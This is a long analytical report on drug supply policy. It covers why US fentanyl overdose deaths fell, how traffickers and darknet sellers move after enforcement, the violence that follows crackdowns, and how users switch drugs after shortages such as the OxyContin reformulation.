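Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription in March 2023. An early study found that only about 9 per cent of pharmacies stocked it. Ambulance call-outs involving naloxone fell from 32,000–37,000 a month in 2022 to 23,000–26,000 in 2025. The share of patients who had received it before the ambulance arrived rose only from 16 to 20 per cent, and better record-keeping may explain much of that increase. Midgette and Reuter infer that fewer people were overdosing. But people who revive a friend may not call an ambulance, so these records could miss some of naloxone's effect.

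Emergency-department data suggest that overdose survival may have improved more recently. HealthDay's *CDC Launches New Channel To Track US Overdose Deaths And Provide Resources* (2026) reports that overdose deaths fell by 12.3 per cent in the year to March 2026, but that the share of emergency visits for suspected overdoses fell by only 2.6 per cent. These visits include overdoses from all drugs, so they don't show how much naloxone contributed.

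In January 2023, the government also abolished the special waiver that doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The number of monthly prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 in the first year, but the number of patients hardly changed. Admissions to treatment for opioid use didn't increase either. With so few additional patients, the new rule seems unlikely to have halved deaths.

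Changes in what dealers sold may have mattered more. Xylazine, an animal tranquilliser, was in about 20 per cent of fentanyl powder in early 2022 and almost 40 per cent within two years. It causes severe wounds and heavy sedation, and naloxone doesn't reverse its effects. In interviews with 52 people in two Midwestern cities, 46 said they had responded to xylazine by using less, changing how they took drugs or stopping altogether. Xylazine also spread from east to west, as the decline in deaths did. This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence is qualitative. A shortage may also have helped xylazine spread, because dealers could have used it to stretch their fentanyl.

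Pills may also have become more consistent in strength. Users are in most danger when a dose is much stronger than they expect, and Mexican factories seem to make more uniform pills than small American operations do. But powder varies widely in purity, from 0.07 to 82 per cent in the samples the DEA tested in 2024, according to Dailyfly's *DEA Report Finds Fentanyl Purity Falling, But no Less Dangerous*. Dasgupta also points out that deaths began falling before reports of more consistent pills became widespread.

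Deaths may also have fallen because fewer vulnerable users were left. Fentanyl-related overdoses killed 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023. The official survey estimated that 816,000 Americans used fentanyl in 2023. If that were right, 70,000 deaths a year would be almost 9 per cent of users. Midgette and Reuter think the survey greatly underestimates use, partly because many people don't know their drugs contain fentanyl. If there were 4 million users, less than 2 per cent would die each year, which is too few to halve deaths in two years. Surviving users may also have learned to handle stronger drugs, but deaths in New York City doubled between 2019 and 2022 even though fentanyl had reached the city early.

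Dasgupta puts more emphasis on behaviour changes, such as smoking instead of injecting, and on fewer young people starting to use opioids. He also sees a broader recovery from the pandemic, since homicides and road deaths fell over a similar period. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, whose commentary Cato describes, argue that deaths were returning to their long-term trend after a pandemic surge. That trend was upward, so returning to it should have left deaths above their pre-pandemic level, but they are now at their lowest in about a decade. Burke and Jalal suggest that the pandemic may have killed many of the most vulnerable users early, which could temporarily push deaths below the trend.

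A general social recovery also doesn't explain why overdose deaths without fentanyl stayed level. Dasgupta and colleagues note that stimulant deaths have fallen too, but many of those deaths also involved fentanyl. The decline was concentrated in fentanyl deaths, which suggests a change in the fentanyl market or in how people used the drug. A supply disruption probably contributed, especially from late 2023, but the evidence isn't good enough to say how much.

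### Deaths and seizures since 2025

Dasgupta estimates that 66,937 people died of overdoses in the 12 months to April 2026, 40.5 per cent below the peak. But deaths rose in 430 counties in the year to March, according to Jennings (2026) in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*.

WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026) reports that deaths nationwide had already fallen by about a third when President Trump took office in January 2025. The White House attributes the decline to his border security and attacks on traffickers. Those policies can't have started it, but they may have helped to sustain it.

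Recent seizure figures don't show whether the supply is still shrinking. Fentanyl seizures at the Mexican border in 2026 were almost half their 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Cárteles adoptan nuevas formas de traficar fentanilo a EEUU* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that smugglers had switched from pills to purer powder and were still moving a significant amount of fentanyl. Purer shipments could be consistent with weak street drugs if dealers dilute the powder after it crosses the border. A senior drug enforcement official told Inter-American Dialogue that seizures had also fallen because the government was no longer looking, having moved thousands of agents from drug cases to immigration.

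## Where do sellers go when a route or market is closed?

When police close a smuggling route, smugglers usually still have drugs to sell and customers who want them. They can take another road or sea lane, much as traders have sent restricted AI chips through third countries. Farmers who lose a crop can plant elsewhere, as some Afghan poppy growers did after the Taliban's ban. If police break up an organisation, a rival can take over its territory. A dealer who loses one website can open an account on another.

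Critics of drug enforcement often argue that suppressing the trade in one place moves it to another, which they call the balloon effect. The usual example is coca. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) cites descriptive evidence that eradication in Bolivia and Peru in the 1990s pushed cultivation into Colombia. Colombian eradication in the 2000s then pushed it back to Bolivia and Peru, and the total area under coca didn't change. Eradication may still have limited cultivation, because farmers might have planted more coca without it.

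### Full and partial displacement

Suppose smugglers bring 10 tonnes of cocaine a month through a port, and police close it. If all 10 tonnes arrive through another port at the same cost, displacement is full and buyers are unaffected. If each kilogram now costs $500 more to deliver, or only 8 tonnes arrive, displacement is partial and cocaine is slightly less available. Smugglers switch ports in both cases, so evidence that they moved doesn't show that enforcement failed.

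Displacement should normally be partial, because smugglers who were already using the cheapest route they knew have to switch to a more expensive one. But the difference in cost may be small. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) puts the basic cost of moving a kilogram of cocaine through Central America at $160 by sea, $371 by land and $3,486 by air, before adjusting for distance. Switching from sea to land would add $211, or about 0.2 per cent of a retail price of $100,000, and switching from sea to air would add about 3 per cent.

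The new route can even be better. American cocaine prices kept falling in the 1980s while smugglers moved from Miami to the southwest border, so the move can't have cost them very much.

### Trafficking routes in Mexico

Mayors from President Calderón's party, the PAN, helped carry out his crackdown on Mexican drug traffickers. The municipalities that elected these mayors may have differed from others in ways that also affected the drug trade, so Dell compared municipalities where a PAN candidate narrowly won with those where one narrowly lost. The two groups had similar characteristics and similar trends in violence before the elections.

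To find out where traffickers went, Dell modelled the Mexican road network and calculated the cheapest route from each drug-producing municipality to the American border or a major port. Whenever a PAN mayor took office after a narrow win, Dell treated that municipality as impassable and recalculated the routes. Some other municipalities then gained a predicted route for reasons unrelated to their own politics. If traffickers took these new routes, officers along them should have started to find more drugs.

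The chance of a seizure in a given month rose from 5.4 to 7 per cent in municipalities that gained a predicted route, and the value of the drugs seized rose by about 18 per cent. These figures cover marijuana, heroin and methamphetamine made in Mexico. Dell left out cocaine because its entry points into Mexico change often and are less well known.

Cocaine seizures didn't change in the municipalities along the new routes, which suggests that the increase in other drug seizures there wasn't simply due to more policing. The result also held when Dell excluded municipalities that bordered one with a new PAN mayor. When she included elections up to 2010, the result was weaker and the increase in value was no longer statistically significant.

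Dell's results are good evidence that some traffic moved, but they don't show how much. She couldn't estimate the share that moved because nobody knew what quantity of drugs each route had carried, or how the crackdown had changed the chance of a seizure. She thinks a large and lasting reduction in supply is unlikely, partly because Mexican traffickers sold more heroin in the United States during the crackdown than before it.

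### Cocaine routes through Central America

Magliocca and colleagues built a computer simulation of Central America to study how traffickers adapt over a longer period. In the simulation, two competing trafficking organisations direct local groups, which move cocaine between fixed locations. A single interdiction force represents the region's police, coastguards and armed forces.

Each simulated month, the organisations choose which locations to use and the force chooses which routes to police. The force seizes any load on a route it polices, and the groups at both ends then expect more risk there. If an organisation loses more than it will tolerate, it opens new locations. Otherwise it stops using its riskiest locations, which also leaves fewer middlemen to share the profits.

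These simple rules reproduced much of what happened between the early 2000s and 2014. Long, direct trips to Guatemala and Honduras were the most profitable at first, but they gave the force more chance to intercept a load. As losses mounted, the simulated traffickers switched to shorter trips and began using countries further south, as real traffickers had. The simulated flows broadly matched American government estimates in seven of the eight areas that Magliocca and colleagues examined. When they removed the two organisations and left the local groups to act alone, no simulated cocaine went to some remote areas that real traffickers had used.

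Traffickers entering a new area first concentrated their shipments in one or a few places. As interdiction caught up with them, they split the cocaine into smaller flows through more places, a pattern researchers call the cockroach effect. The actual area that American forces and their partners had to watch grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017.

Giving the simulated force more capacity increased the weight of cocaine it seized. But beyond the baseline level, extra capacity didn't significantly increase the value of those seizures or reduce the number of places traffickers used. One reason may be that the simulated organisations are more willing to lose large loads early in the journey, when cocaine is cheaper.

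Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction made trafficking as widespread as it is. Their simulation supports this as an account of where traffickers go, but it provides much less evidence about availability. They took the amount of cocaine entering the region from official estimates, so the simulated traffickers couldn't respond to losses by sending less. They also tuned the simulation to records from several of the areas they used to judge it, which makes the close match less impressive.

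### When supply did fall

Displacement may have been far from complete in Colombia. In 2006, the government shifted its efforts from destroying coca crops to seizing cocaine and destroying laboratories. Seizures rose from 127 tonnes that year to 203 tonnes in 2009, while the estimated supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 to 200 tonnes.

American cocaine prices rose over the same period. In a summary of their research for the Cato Institute, the economists Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo report that the price of a pure gram rose from about $135 to $185 in purchases of up to two grams, and from $40 to $68 in purchases of 10 to 50 grams. Prices shouldn't have risen like this if producers in Peru and Bolivia had quickly replaced all the missing cocaine.

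It is less clear that seizures caused the shortage. Seizures rose by 76 tonnes while the cocaine supply fell by 322 tonnes, so the extra seizures account for less than a quarter of the fall. Destroying laboratories may explain some of the rest, and the production estimates may be wrong. The American chemical restriction and Calderón's crackdown both date from December 2006 and are rival explanations for much the same price rise.

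Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020), in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, partly avoided this problem by using monthly data from December 2006 to December 2010. They tested whether violence in Mexico rose in months when Colombian officers seized more cocaine. Both countries had changed their drug policies in 2006, but Mexican policy was unlikely to change from month to month in step with Colombian seizures.

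Castillo and colleagues' estimates imply that a 10 per cent increase in monthly seizures raised the homicide rate by 0.6 to 0.9 per cent across Mexico. In the fifth of municipalities nearest the American border, the increase was 1.2 to 1.6 per cent. Among municipalities with cartels, violence rose only in those with at least two. They think the shortages gave cartels more revenue to fight over.

They attribute 10 to 14 per cent of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009 to the fall in Colombian cocaine supply. This figure is less reliable than the monthly estimates because it applies the effect of short-term changes in seizures to a much larger fall in supply that had other causes too. The monthly estimates depend on the assumption that Colombian seizures affected Mexican cartels only by making cocaine scarcer.

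### Fentanyl production moves to Mexico

The fentanyl trade shifted between countries and between stages of production. In the mid-2010s, Chinese companies sold finished fentanyl online and mailed it to American buyers. China banned individual versions of the drug, but chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that was still legal. On May 1, 2019, China closed this loophole by controlling all fentanyl-type drugs.

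Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then dwindled. Chinese suppliers sold precursors to Mexican traffickers instead. Mexican groups had begun making fentanyl before 2019, so the Chinese control probably sped up a move already under way.

The control seems to have stopped most of the trade it was aimed at without making fentanyl scarce in the United States. Deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 71,000 in 2021, according to federal death records. The pandemic may have contributed to the rise, and deaths don't directly measure supply, but an increase this large would be hard to reconcile with a serious shortage.

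Mexican traffickers were well placed to take over because they already had smuggling routes and American wholesalers, and fentanyl is so potent that they needed to move very little of it. Small American dealers who had ordered by post may have found the drug harder to get, but they could buy from the traffickers' distributors. If Chinese action on precursors contributed to the shortage after 2023, it was probably because those chemicals were harder to replace than the Chinese factories that had made the finished drug.

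### Online drug markets

On a darknet market, many independent sellers list drugs on one website, which people reach through software that hides their location. Buyers usually pay in cryptocurrency and receive the drugs by post. They can't inspect the goods or identify the seller, so they rely heavily on ratings from earlier customers. If police close the website, sellers lose their listings but often keep their stock and can open an account elsewhere within days.

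In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed several online drug markets in Operation Onymous. These included Silk Road 2.0, the successor to a market that American police had closed the year before. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked the number of seller names across 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015. The number fell by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after the closure of Evolution, then the largest market, whose operators had disappeared with their customers' money.

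Since this count covered many markets, a seller who moved from one to another would not have reduced it. Some of the missing sellers probably stopped trading, at least for a while. Others may have been extra names dropped by sellers who kept trading under a single name.

Closing darknet markets doesn't seem to have reduced trade for long. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that sellers and buyers adapted and that the impact of Operation Onymous was limited in time and scope. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) cites Carnegie Mellon University research that found total trade across darknet markets was higher after the closures of both the original Silk Road and its successor than before. It also cites work by sociologist Isak Ladegaard that links press coverage of the closures to the increase in sales. Publicity may have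 brought in customers who had never heard of these markets.

In Operation Bayonet, police tried to make it riskier for users of a closed market to move to another one. The FBI took down AlphaBay in early July 2017 without announcing that it was responsible. American officials said the market had 40,000 sellers and more than 200,000 buyers. Many users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and turned off the encryption on private messages so they could read customers' addresses. They closed it on July 20 and told the public what they had done.

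Van Wegberg and Verburgh examined all 220 sellers who joined the forum of another market, Dream Market, in July and August. They searched for each seller's username and PGP key, a code sellers use to encrypt messages and prove their identity. They found that 131 of the 220 (about 60 per cent) had previously sold on AlphaBay, Hansa or both. That total suggests that about half of the 220 had sold only on AlphaBay, although the article's text gives the share as 40 per cent. Only 2 per cent had sold only on Hansa.

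About two-thirds of the 131 sellers kept both their username and their key. The rest changed one or both, but van Wegberg and Verburgh could still trace them. The other 40 per cent of new sellers had no visible history.

The study shows where Dream Market's new sellers came from, but not what share of AlphaBay's sellers moved and what share gave up. The 131 sellers are a tiny fraction of the 40,000 that officials had counted. Some of the others may have gone to different markets or avoided the Dream Market forum, and many of the 40,000 accounts may have been inactive.

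The timing suggests that closing Hansa had a different effect from closing AlphaBay. AlphaBay sellers began arriving at Dream Market immediately after AlphaBay closed. After the Hansa announcement, few recognisable Hansa sellers arrived, but the number of sellers with no history kept growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of them were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities.

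Sellers had good reason to change their usernames and keys after Hansa closed. When an ordinary market closes, sellers lose a place to sell and perhaps some money the market was holding for them. After Hansa, they also had to assume that police had their messages and might connect their usernames to real people, and they knew that police could be running the next market they joined. A seller who changed his name and key was safer, but he lost the ratings that had brought him customers. Buyers then found it harder to tell reliable dealers from fraudsters, which made drugs less available to them even if prices stayed the same.

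But Hansa was small, so few of its sellers would have turned up elsewhere anyway. Some of the sellers without a history may really have been new to the business. In *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, Bradley and Stringhini (2019) used Reddit discussions to compare Bayonet with Operation Hyperion, another police operation against darknet users, and judged that Bayonet had more impact. That supports the idea that Bayonet unsettled people, although anxious posts don't show that anyone stopped buying.

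Any damage Bayonet did to trust wasn't permanent. Dream Market roughly doubled its users to nearly 20,000 in the first nine months of 2017, and most of the growth came after AlphaBay closed. In June 2025, European police closed the market Archetyp, which had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings, according to GI-TOC's *An archetypal drug market*. User counts from different markets aren't strictly comparable, but many people were still willing to use darknet markets eight years after Bayonet.

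### Violence as a cost of displacement

Sellers who move may have to fight for territory, and an organisation that police have weakened may have to defend its own. Dell found that a narrow PAN victory led to 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 residents a year. More than 85 per cent of drug-related violence in Mexico consisted of traffickers killing one another. The increase was concentrated in places where a major trafficking organisation's territory bordered a rival's, which suggests that rivals were trying to take over after a crackdown.

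When a municipality gained a predicted route, its chance of a drug-related homicide in a given month also rose, from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent. Dell estimates that the direct effects at the site of the crackdown were about 30 times larger overall, though her model probably missed some of the places where traffickers went.

Dell's account may help explain how enforcement could cause violence without much effect on prices, the puzzle Mejía raised. In this account, a crackdown makes territory easier to capture, so rivals may fight over it even if the price of drugs hasn't changed, whereas Castillo and colleagues' explanation requires scarcity.

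Systematic reviews find that violence often increases after enforcement. *Effect of drug law enforcement on drug market violence* (Werb and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies, 14 of which reported that enforcement made violence worse. Two of the 15 were mathematical models rather than observations of real markets. *The impact of drug-related law enforcement activity on serious violence and homicide* (Wadsworth, Pardal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 later studies for the British government.

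| Type of enforcement | Studies | Main findings on violence |
|---|---|---|
| Policing a chosen area or group | 7 | Mixed, but four found a decrease |
| Arresting or killing leaders | 7 | Six found an increase, and three of these also found a decrease |
| Attacking or removing other members | 4 | All found an increase |
| Drug arrests or charges | 4 | Three found an increase |
| Crop eradication | 6 | Strong association with an increase |
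| Drug seizures | 3 | Association with an increase |
| Military operations | 3 | All found an increase |

Whether removing a leader appears to reduce violence depends partly on when researchers measured it. In Mexico, Phillips found that drug-related homicides were 12 per cent lower in the three months after police or soldiers removed a leader. Six to nine months afterwards, they were 5 per cent higher for each leader removed. In Chicago, Vargas found that violence rose for a month after police arrested the leader of the 22 Boys gang, as neighbouring gangs tried to take its territory, and then fell in the second month. The arrest of another gang's leader had no detectable effect.

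Wadsworth and colleagues found the best results where police focused on a small area and stayed there. In High Point, North Carolina, police threatened known dealers with punishment if they reoffended, and residents told them to stop. Violent crime fell by 13 to 18 per cent in the targeted neighbourhoods compared with the rest of the city, and it didn't rise in the surrounding areas. Another study, which Wadsworth and colleagues rated as low quality, estimated that police occupations of favelas in Rio de Janeiro prevented 64 deaths but displaced 30 to other favelas, for a net reduction of 34. Neither result shows whether drugs became harder to buy.

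The reviews don't show that enforcement always causes violence. Governments often intervene where they expect trouble, which can make enforcement look more harmful than it is. Fourteen of the 33 later studies were about Mexico, where heavily armed groups were competing for a very profitable trade, and none were about Britain. Police outside Mexico may be able to arrest dealers without setting off fighting between cartels.

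*The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) uses a theoretical model to show that seizures can increase violence by raising traffickers' profits. In the model, killing leaders makes their successors more short-sighted and less willing to keep the peace. The paper concludes that a government can reduce violence without increasing the drug supply only by concentrating on the most violent traffickers.

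## What do users take when a drug becomes scarce?

When a drug becomes scarce, some users take less of it or stop, and others switch to another drug. A control can make a drug much harder to get and still fail in its purpose, because the substitute may be more dangerous.

Suppose a control leads 100 people to give up a drug that was causing each of them one unit of harm a year. Of these, 40 stop using drugs altogether and 60 switch to a substitute.

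| Harm per user of the substitute | Harm avoided | Harm added | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 100 | 30 | −70 |
| The same | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Twice as much | 100 | 120 | +20 |

Total harm rises when the share of users who switch, multiplied by the substitute's harm relative to the original drug's, is greater than one. In this example, the control leaves total harm unchanged if the substitute is about 1.7 times as harmful as the original. If the substitute were ten times as harmful, the control would increase total harm if more than one user in ten switched. Statistics on the original drug alone would show the same success in every case.

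### OxyContin and heroin

The best-studied case is OxyContin, a brand of the prescription opioid oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in the United States in 1996. Each pill held a large dose and released it over 12 hours. People who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010, without public notice, Purdue stopped shipping the old pill and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed.

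Purdue's withdrawal of the old pill is a good test of substitution, although the police had no part in it. Purdue was the only legal maker and withdrew the pill from the whole country at once, so no other company could supply it. Users could make up for the loss only by switching to other drugs.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before the drug was reformulated in 2010, the share of people misusing it ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. Misuse fell by about 40 per cent nationally between 2010 and 2014, and it fell most in the states where it had been most common.

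Before 2010, heroin death rates were almost the same in high-misuse and low-misuse states and followed the same trend. Afterwards they rose much faster in the high-misuse states. A state with initial misuse one standard deviation higher had at least 0.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. The average rate before the reformulation was about 1 per 100,000. Alpert and colleagues calculated that the reformulated pill might explain as much as 80 per cent of the threefold national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths, although their estimates for prescription opioids were imprecise.

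Other opioid policies changed around the same time, including a crackdown on Florida clinics that sold prescriptions freely. But general painkiller misuse did not predict a rise in heroin deaths once Alpert and colleagues accounted for OxyContin misuse. Leaving Florida out of the analysis also made little difference to the results.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018), Evans, Lieber and Power tested every possible date between 2009 and 2011 to find when the trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths changed most sharply. Prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids in federal shipment records showed a significant downward break in that quarter.

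They also divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone pharmacies had received and how many people had died from heroin before the reformulation. Heroin deaths rose most where both figures had been high. In the other three groups, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the reformulation, so the new pill may have saved some lives in places where heroin was harder to find or fewer people misused oxycodone.

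Evans and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the national trend of combined opioid and heroin deaths. They concluded that a heroin death had replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, but their result is also consistent with a modest rise or fall in combined deaths.

Heroin deaths could rise this much even if most users never took heroin. In a survey of people in drug treatment, about a third had switched drugs in response to the new pill, and about 70 per cent of those had moved to heroin. That is less than a quarter of those surveyed, and people in treatment are probably more dependent than most users. Heroin is much more lethal than OxyContin, so a small number of switchers can cancel out the benefit to everyone else.

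### Did users switch to other pills instead?

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) argues that earlier researchers overlooked generic oxycodone, which people could still crush. The paper uses sales records that the Washington Post obtained through a court case and that identify the manufacturer of every pill. OxyContin made up only 3 per cent of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20 per cent after adjusting for strength.

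After OxyContin was reformulated, generic oxycodone replaced an estimated 68 per cent of its lost sales in metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse. Heroin deaths later rose in places with high exposure to generic oxycodone, but exposure to OxyContin didn't predict them. When Zhang and Guth left the generic pills out of their analysis, they got the same results as the earlier studies. They concluded that the reformulation had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths.

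This is a serious challenge to the claim that the new pill caused the heroin epidemic. But Zhang and Guth's measure of exposure relies partly on legal sales, which include pills taken by ordinary patients. Their account also needs an explanation for why the national trend in heroin deaths changed within a month of the reformulation. Under either account, the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse but not overall overdose deaths. The accounts differ on whether users moved to something deadlier or to much the same drug under another name.

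Evidence from West Virginia gives some support to Zhang and Guth. In *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied the rise in the share of the state's opioid deaths that involved heroin or illicit synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. The timing of the rise matched the peak in shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, in the third quarter of 2011, more closely than the reformulation a year earlier. But when they measured shipments by the strength of the pills instead of their number, the peak came in late 2012 and was a worse match than the reformulation.

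Heroin had also been getting cheaper for years. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites an estimate that the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008. This helps explain why heroin was such an attractive substitute, but not why deaths began rising so abruptly in 2010. Evans and colleagues calculated that the small price fall between 2010 and 2012 could explain the rise in deaths only if the elasticity of demand were above 15, many times higher than any estimate given earlier.

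### The longer-run effect

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017. The gap in overdose deaths between high-misuse and low-misuse states kept growing, and first-time admissions to treatment for heroin rose faster in the high-misuse states. These results are the opposite of what would be expected if making OxyContin harder to misuse had brought delayed benefits by reducing the number of new users.

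By 2017, a state whose initial misuse was one standard deviation higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people than it otherwise would have had. Most of the difference came from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl. Cocaine deaths rose too, but only those that also involved synthetic opioids, which suggests that dealers were mixing fentanyl into cocaine or that people were taking both. Powell and Pacula think that the reformulation enlarged the illegal opioid market and that suppliers brought in fentanyl to meet the extra demand.

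Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation of OxyContin raised the national overdose death rate by 14 per cent in 2013 and by more than 100 per cent in 2017, which implies nearly 38,000 extra deaths in 2017. They warn that this is an extrapolation, because it relies on a hypothetical country where nobody had misused the drug before 2010, and no state came close to zero misuse.

Fentanyl may also have reached some states first for reasons unrelated to the reformulation. Heroin was mostly white powder east of the Mississippi and mostly a sticky black tar further west, and the tar is harder to mix with fentanyl. If the powder-heroin states also had more OxyContin misuse, the comparison would overstate how many deaths the reformulation caused, because some had more to do with the type of heroin on sale. Powell and Pacula's results held when they accounted for several other differences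 between states, but they didn't account for the type of heroin.

### The iron law of prohibition

Some critics of drug enforcement think a shift to deadlier drugs is almost inevitable. The "iron law of prohibition" is their claim that enforcement favours more potent and compact products. The Cato Institute calls it a variant of the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a cheap product and an expensive one makes the expensive one relatively cheaper, so people buy more of it.

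Suppose a kilogram of a weak drug costs $2,000 and contains 1,000 doses, while a kilogram of a strong drug costs $20,000 and contains 10,000 doses. Both cost $2 a dose. If a ban adds $50,000 to the cost of moving a kilogram of either, the weak drug costs $52 a dose and the strong one $7. Smugglers then have good reason to carry the strong drug, as they did to carry spirits instead of beer during American Prohibition.

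In this example, most of the change in relative cost comes from the ban itself, which takes the weak drug from the same cost as the strong one to 7.4 times as much. If the government then doubled the cost of smuggling to $100,000 a kilogram, that ratio would rise only to 8.5, with the weak drug at $102 a dose and the strong one at $12. So even if the iron law is right about prohibition, stricter enforcement of an existing ban may not shift the market much further towards potent drugs.

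The argument also depends on sellers' risks rising with the weight they carry. This is plausible for smuggling, but a street dealer faces much the same risk whether his bag contains a weak drug or a strong one. The iron law should therefore have less effect at the street end of the supply chain, where most of the price of cocaine is added.

Undark (2023) calls the evidence for the law mixed. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the supply-shock paper on fentanyl, points out that legal cannabis has become more potent and wine more alcoholic without any ban. So potency can rise for other reasons, such as consumer taste, though a ban could still raise it further.

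### From heroin to fentanyl

The replacement of heroin by fentanyl looks like strong support for the iron law, and *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* calls it a prime example. In British Columbia, fentanyl has effectively replaced heroin, and laboratories have found it in more than 85 per cent of people killed by drugs since 2018. Its potency greatly helps smugglers, because a small parcel can supply as many doses as a large load of heroin.

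But fentanyl is also much cheaper to produce, because it doesn't require growing poppies. Brookings' *The Opioid Crisis in America* (2020) puts the price of a kilogram of nearly pure fentanyl bought online at about $5,000, compared with $50,000 for a kilogram of pure heroin in the United States. If a kilogram of fentanyl could replace 25 kilograms of heroin, a dealer could spend $5,000 instead of $1.25 million. Part of that gap comes from the cost of smuggling heroin rather than producing it. Still, a saving this large would tempt dealers to switch to fentanyl even if the police ignored them.

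*Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* attributes fentanyl's rise to its lower risk of interception and its cheap production. The timing suggests that low production costs were the more immediate cause. The United States had banned heroin for decades before deaths from synthetic opioids began rising sharply in 2013, so the ban alone can't explain why fentanyl spread when it did. By 2013, Chinese suppliers were offering fentanyl to North American traffickers.

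A heroin shortage doesn't explain the timing either, because cheap, pure heroin was widely available in the United States when fentanyl arrived. A shortage of prescription pills might explain it. *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America* argues that fentanyl probably emerged in response to tighter controls on prescription opioids, because the heroin supply hadn't grown enough to replace the missing pills. This fits Powell and Pacula's results, but it would mean that controls on legal drugs mattered more than enforcement against illegal ones.

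Most users didn't choose fentanyl at first. Dealers mixed it into powder sold as heroin or pressed it into fake prescription tablets, and many customers found out only when they overdosed. Buyers' preferences offer little protection when sellers switch to a more dangerous substitute.

If tougher enforcement always made street drugs stronger, as the iron law predicts, the recent pressure on Chinese precursor suppliers should have made fentanyl stronger. The disputed DEA figures suggest that it became weaker. Dealers added xylazine, but there is no sign of a general move to something even more potent.

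Even so, the switch to fentanyl has made later enforcement harder. According to Scientific American, traffickers could traditionally replace a kilogram of fentanyl in Mexico for about $10,000, and even at $100,000 a kilogram, replacing it would cost only 10 cents a milligram. According to Brookings (2024), synthetic drugs are also hard to detect, and their makers can choose from many alternative precursors.

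### Nitazenes and other new drugs

Canadian authorities now seize carfentanil, a far more potent relative of fentanyl, more often than heroin, according to *Shifting drug markets in North America*. This doesn't show that carfentanil is common, because heroin is no longer among the ten drugs they seize most often. Fentanyl is still the most-seized opioid.

Nitazenes are another family of synthetic opioids, some of them stronger than fentanyl. Chemists first developed them as possible painkillers in the 1950s. Estonia is probably the best example of nitazenes following a shortage. Fentanyl dominated the country's opioid market until police broke up its main suppliers in 2017, and nitazenes spread a few years later. Overdose deaths fell sharply in between, so the shortage seems to have saved lives before nitazenes arrived.

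Nitazenes were already causing concern in Britain in 2021, before the Taliban banned poppy growing, so a heroin shortage caused by the ban can't explain how they first arrived. Such a shortage could still help them spread if Afghan stocks run out.

Users can also switch from new drugs back to old ones. In 2016, Britain banned a wide range of "legal highs", which manufacturers had designed to imitate illegal drugs. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* reports that people who had taken the stimulant versions seem to have returned to cocaine, and that cocaine then appeared in many more deaths. Studies in Germany, which passed a similar law the same year, also found users returning to older drugs. The ban may have moved some people to a more dangerous stimulant, but cocaine was becoming purer and more plentiful across Europe at the same time, so deaths would probably have risen without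 the ban.

### When users don't switch

Several shortages seem to have reduced harm without an equal rise in harm from other drugs. California's 1995 methamphetamine shortage didn't lead to more hospital admissions for cocaine or heroin, and total opioid deaths in Australia stayed low for years after heroin became scarce. Whatever caused the recent fall in American fentanyl deaths, people who gave up fentanyl don't seem to be dying from other drugs in large numbers.

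A control on one drug can also reduce the use of another if people tend to take the two together. Powell and Pacula found that deaths from methamphetamine and similar stimulants initially fell in the states most exposed to the OxyContin reformulation, relative to other states. They suggest that people may have been more likely to combine stimulants with prescription opioids than with heroin.

*Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* adds a 2010 heroin shortage in Western Europe to the known reductions in supply, but describes them all as isolated and temporary.

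### Why the outcome varies

Users are most likely to switch when another drug has nearly the same effect. Generic oxycodone was an almost perfect replacement for the old OxyContin because it contained the same active ingredient and people could still crush it. Heroin was also a close substitute because it acts on the body in a similar way. Cocaine and heroin were much poorer substitutes for methamphetamine, which may be why so few Californians seem to have switched in 1995.

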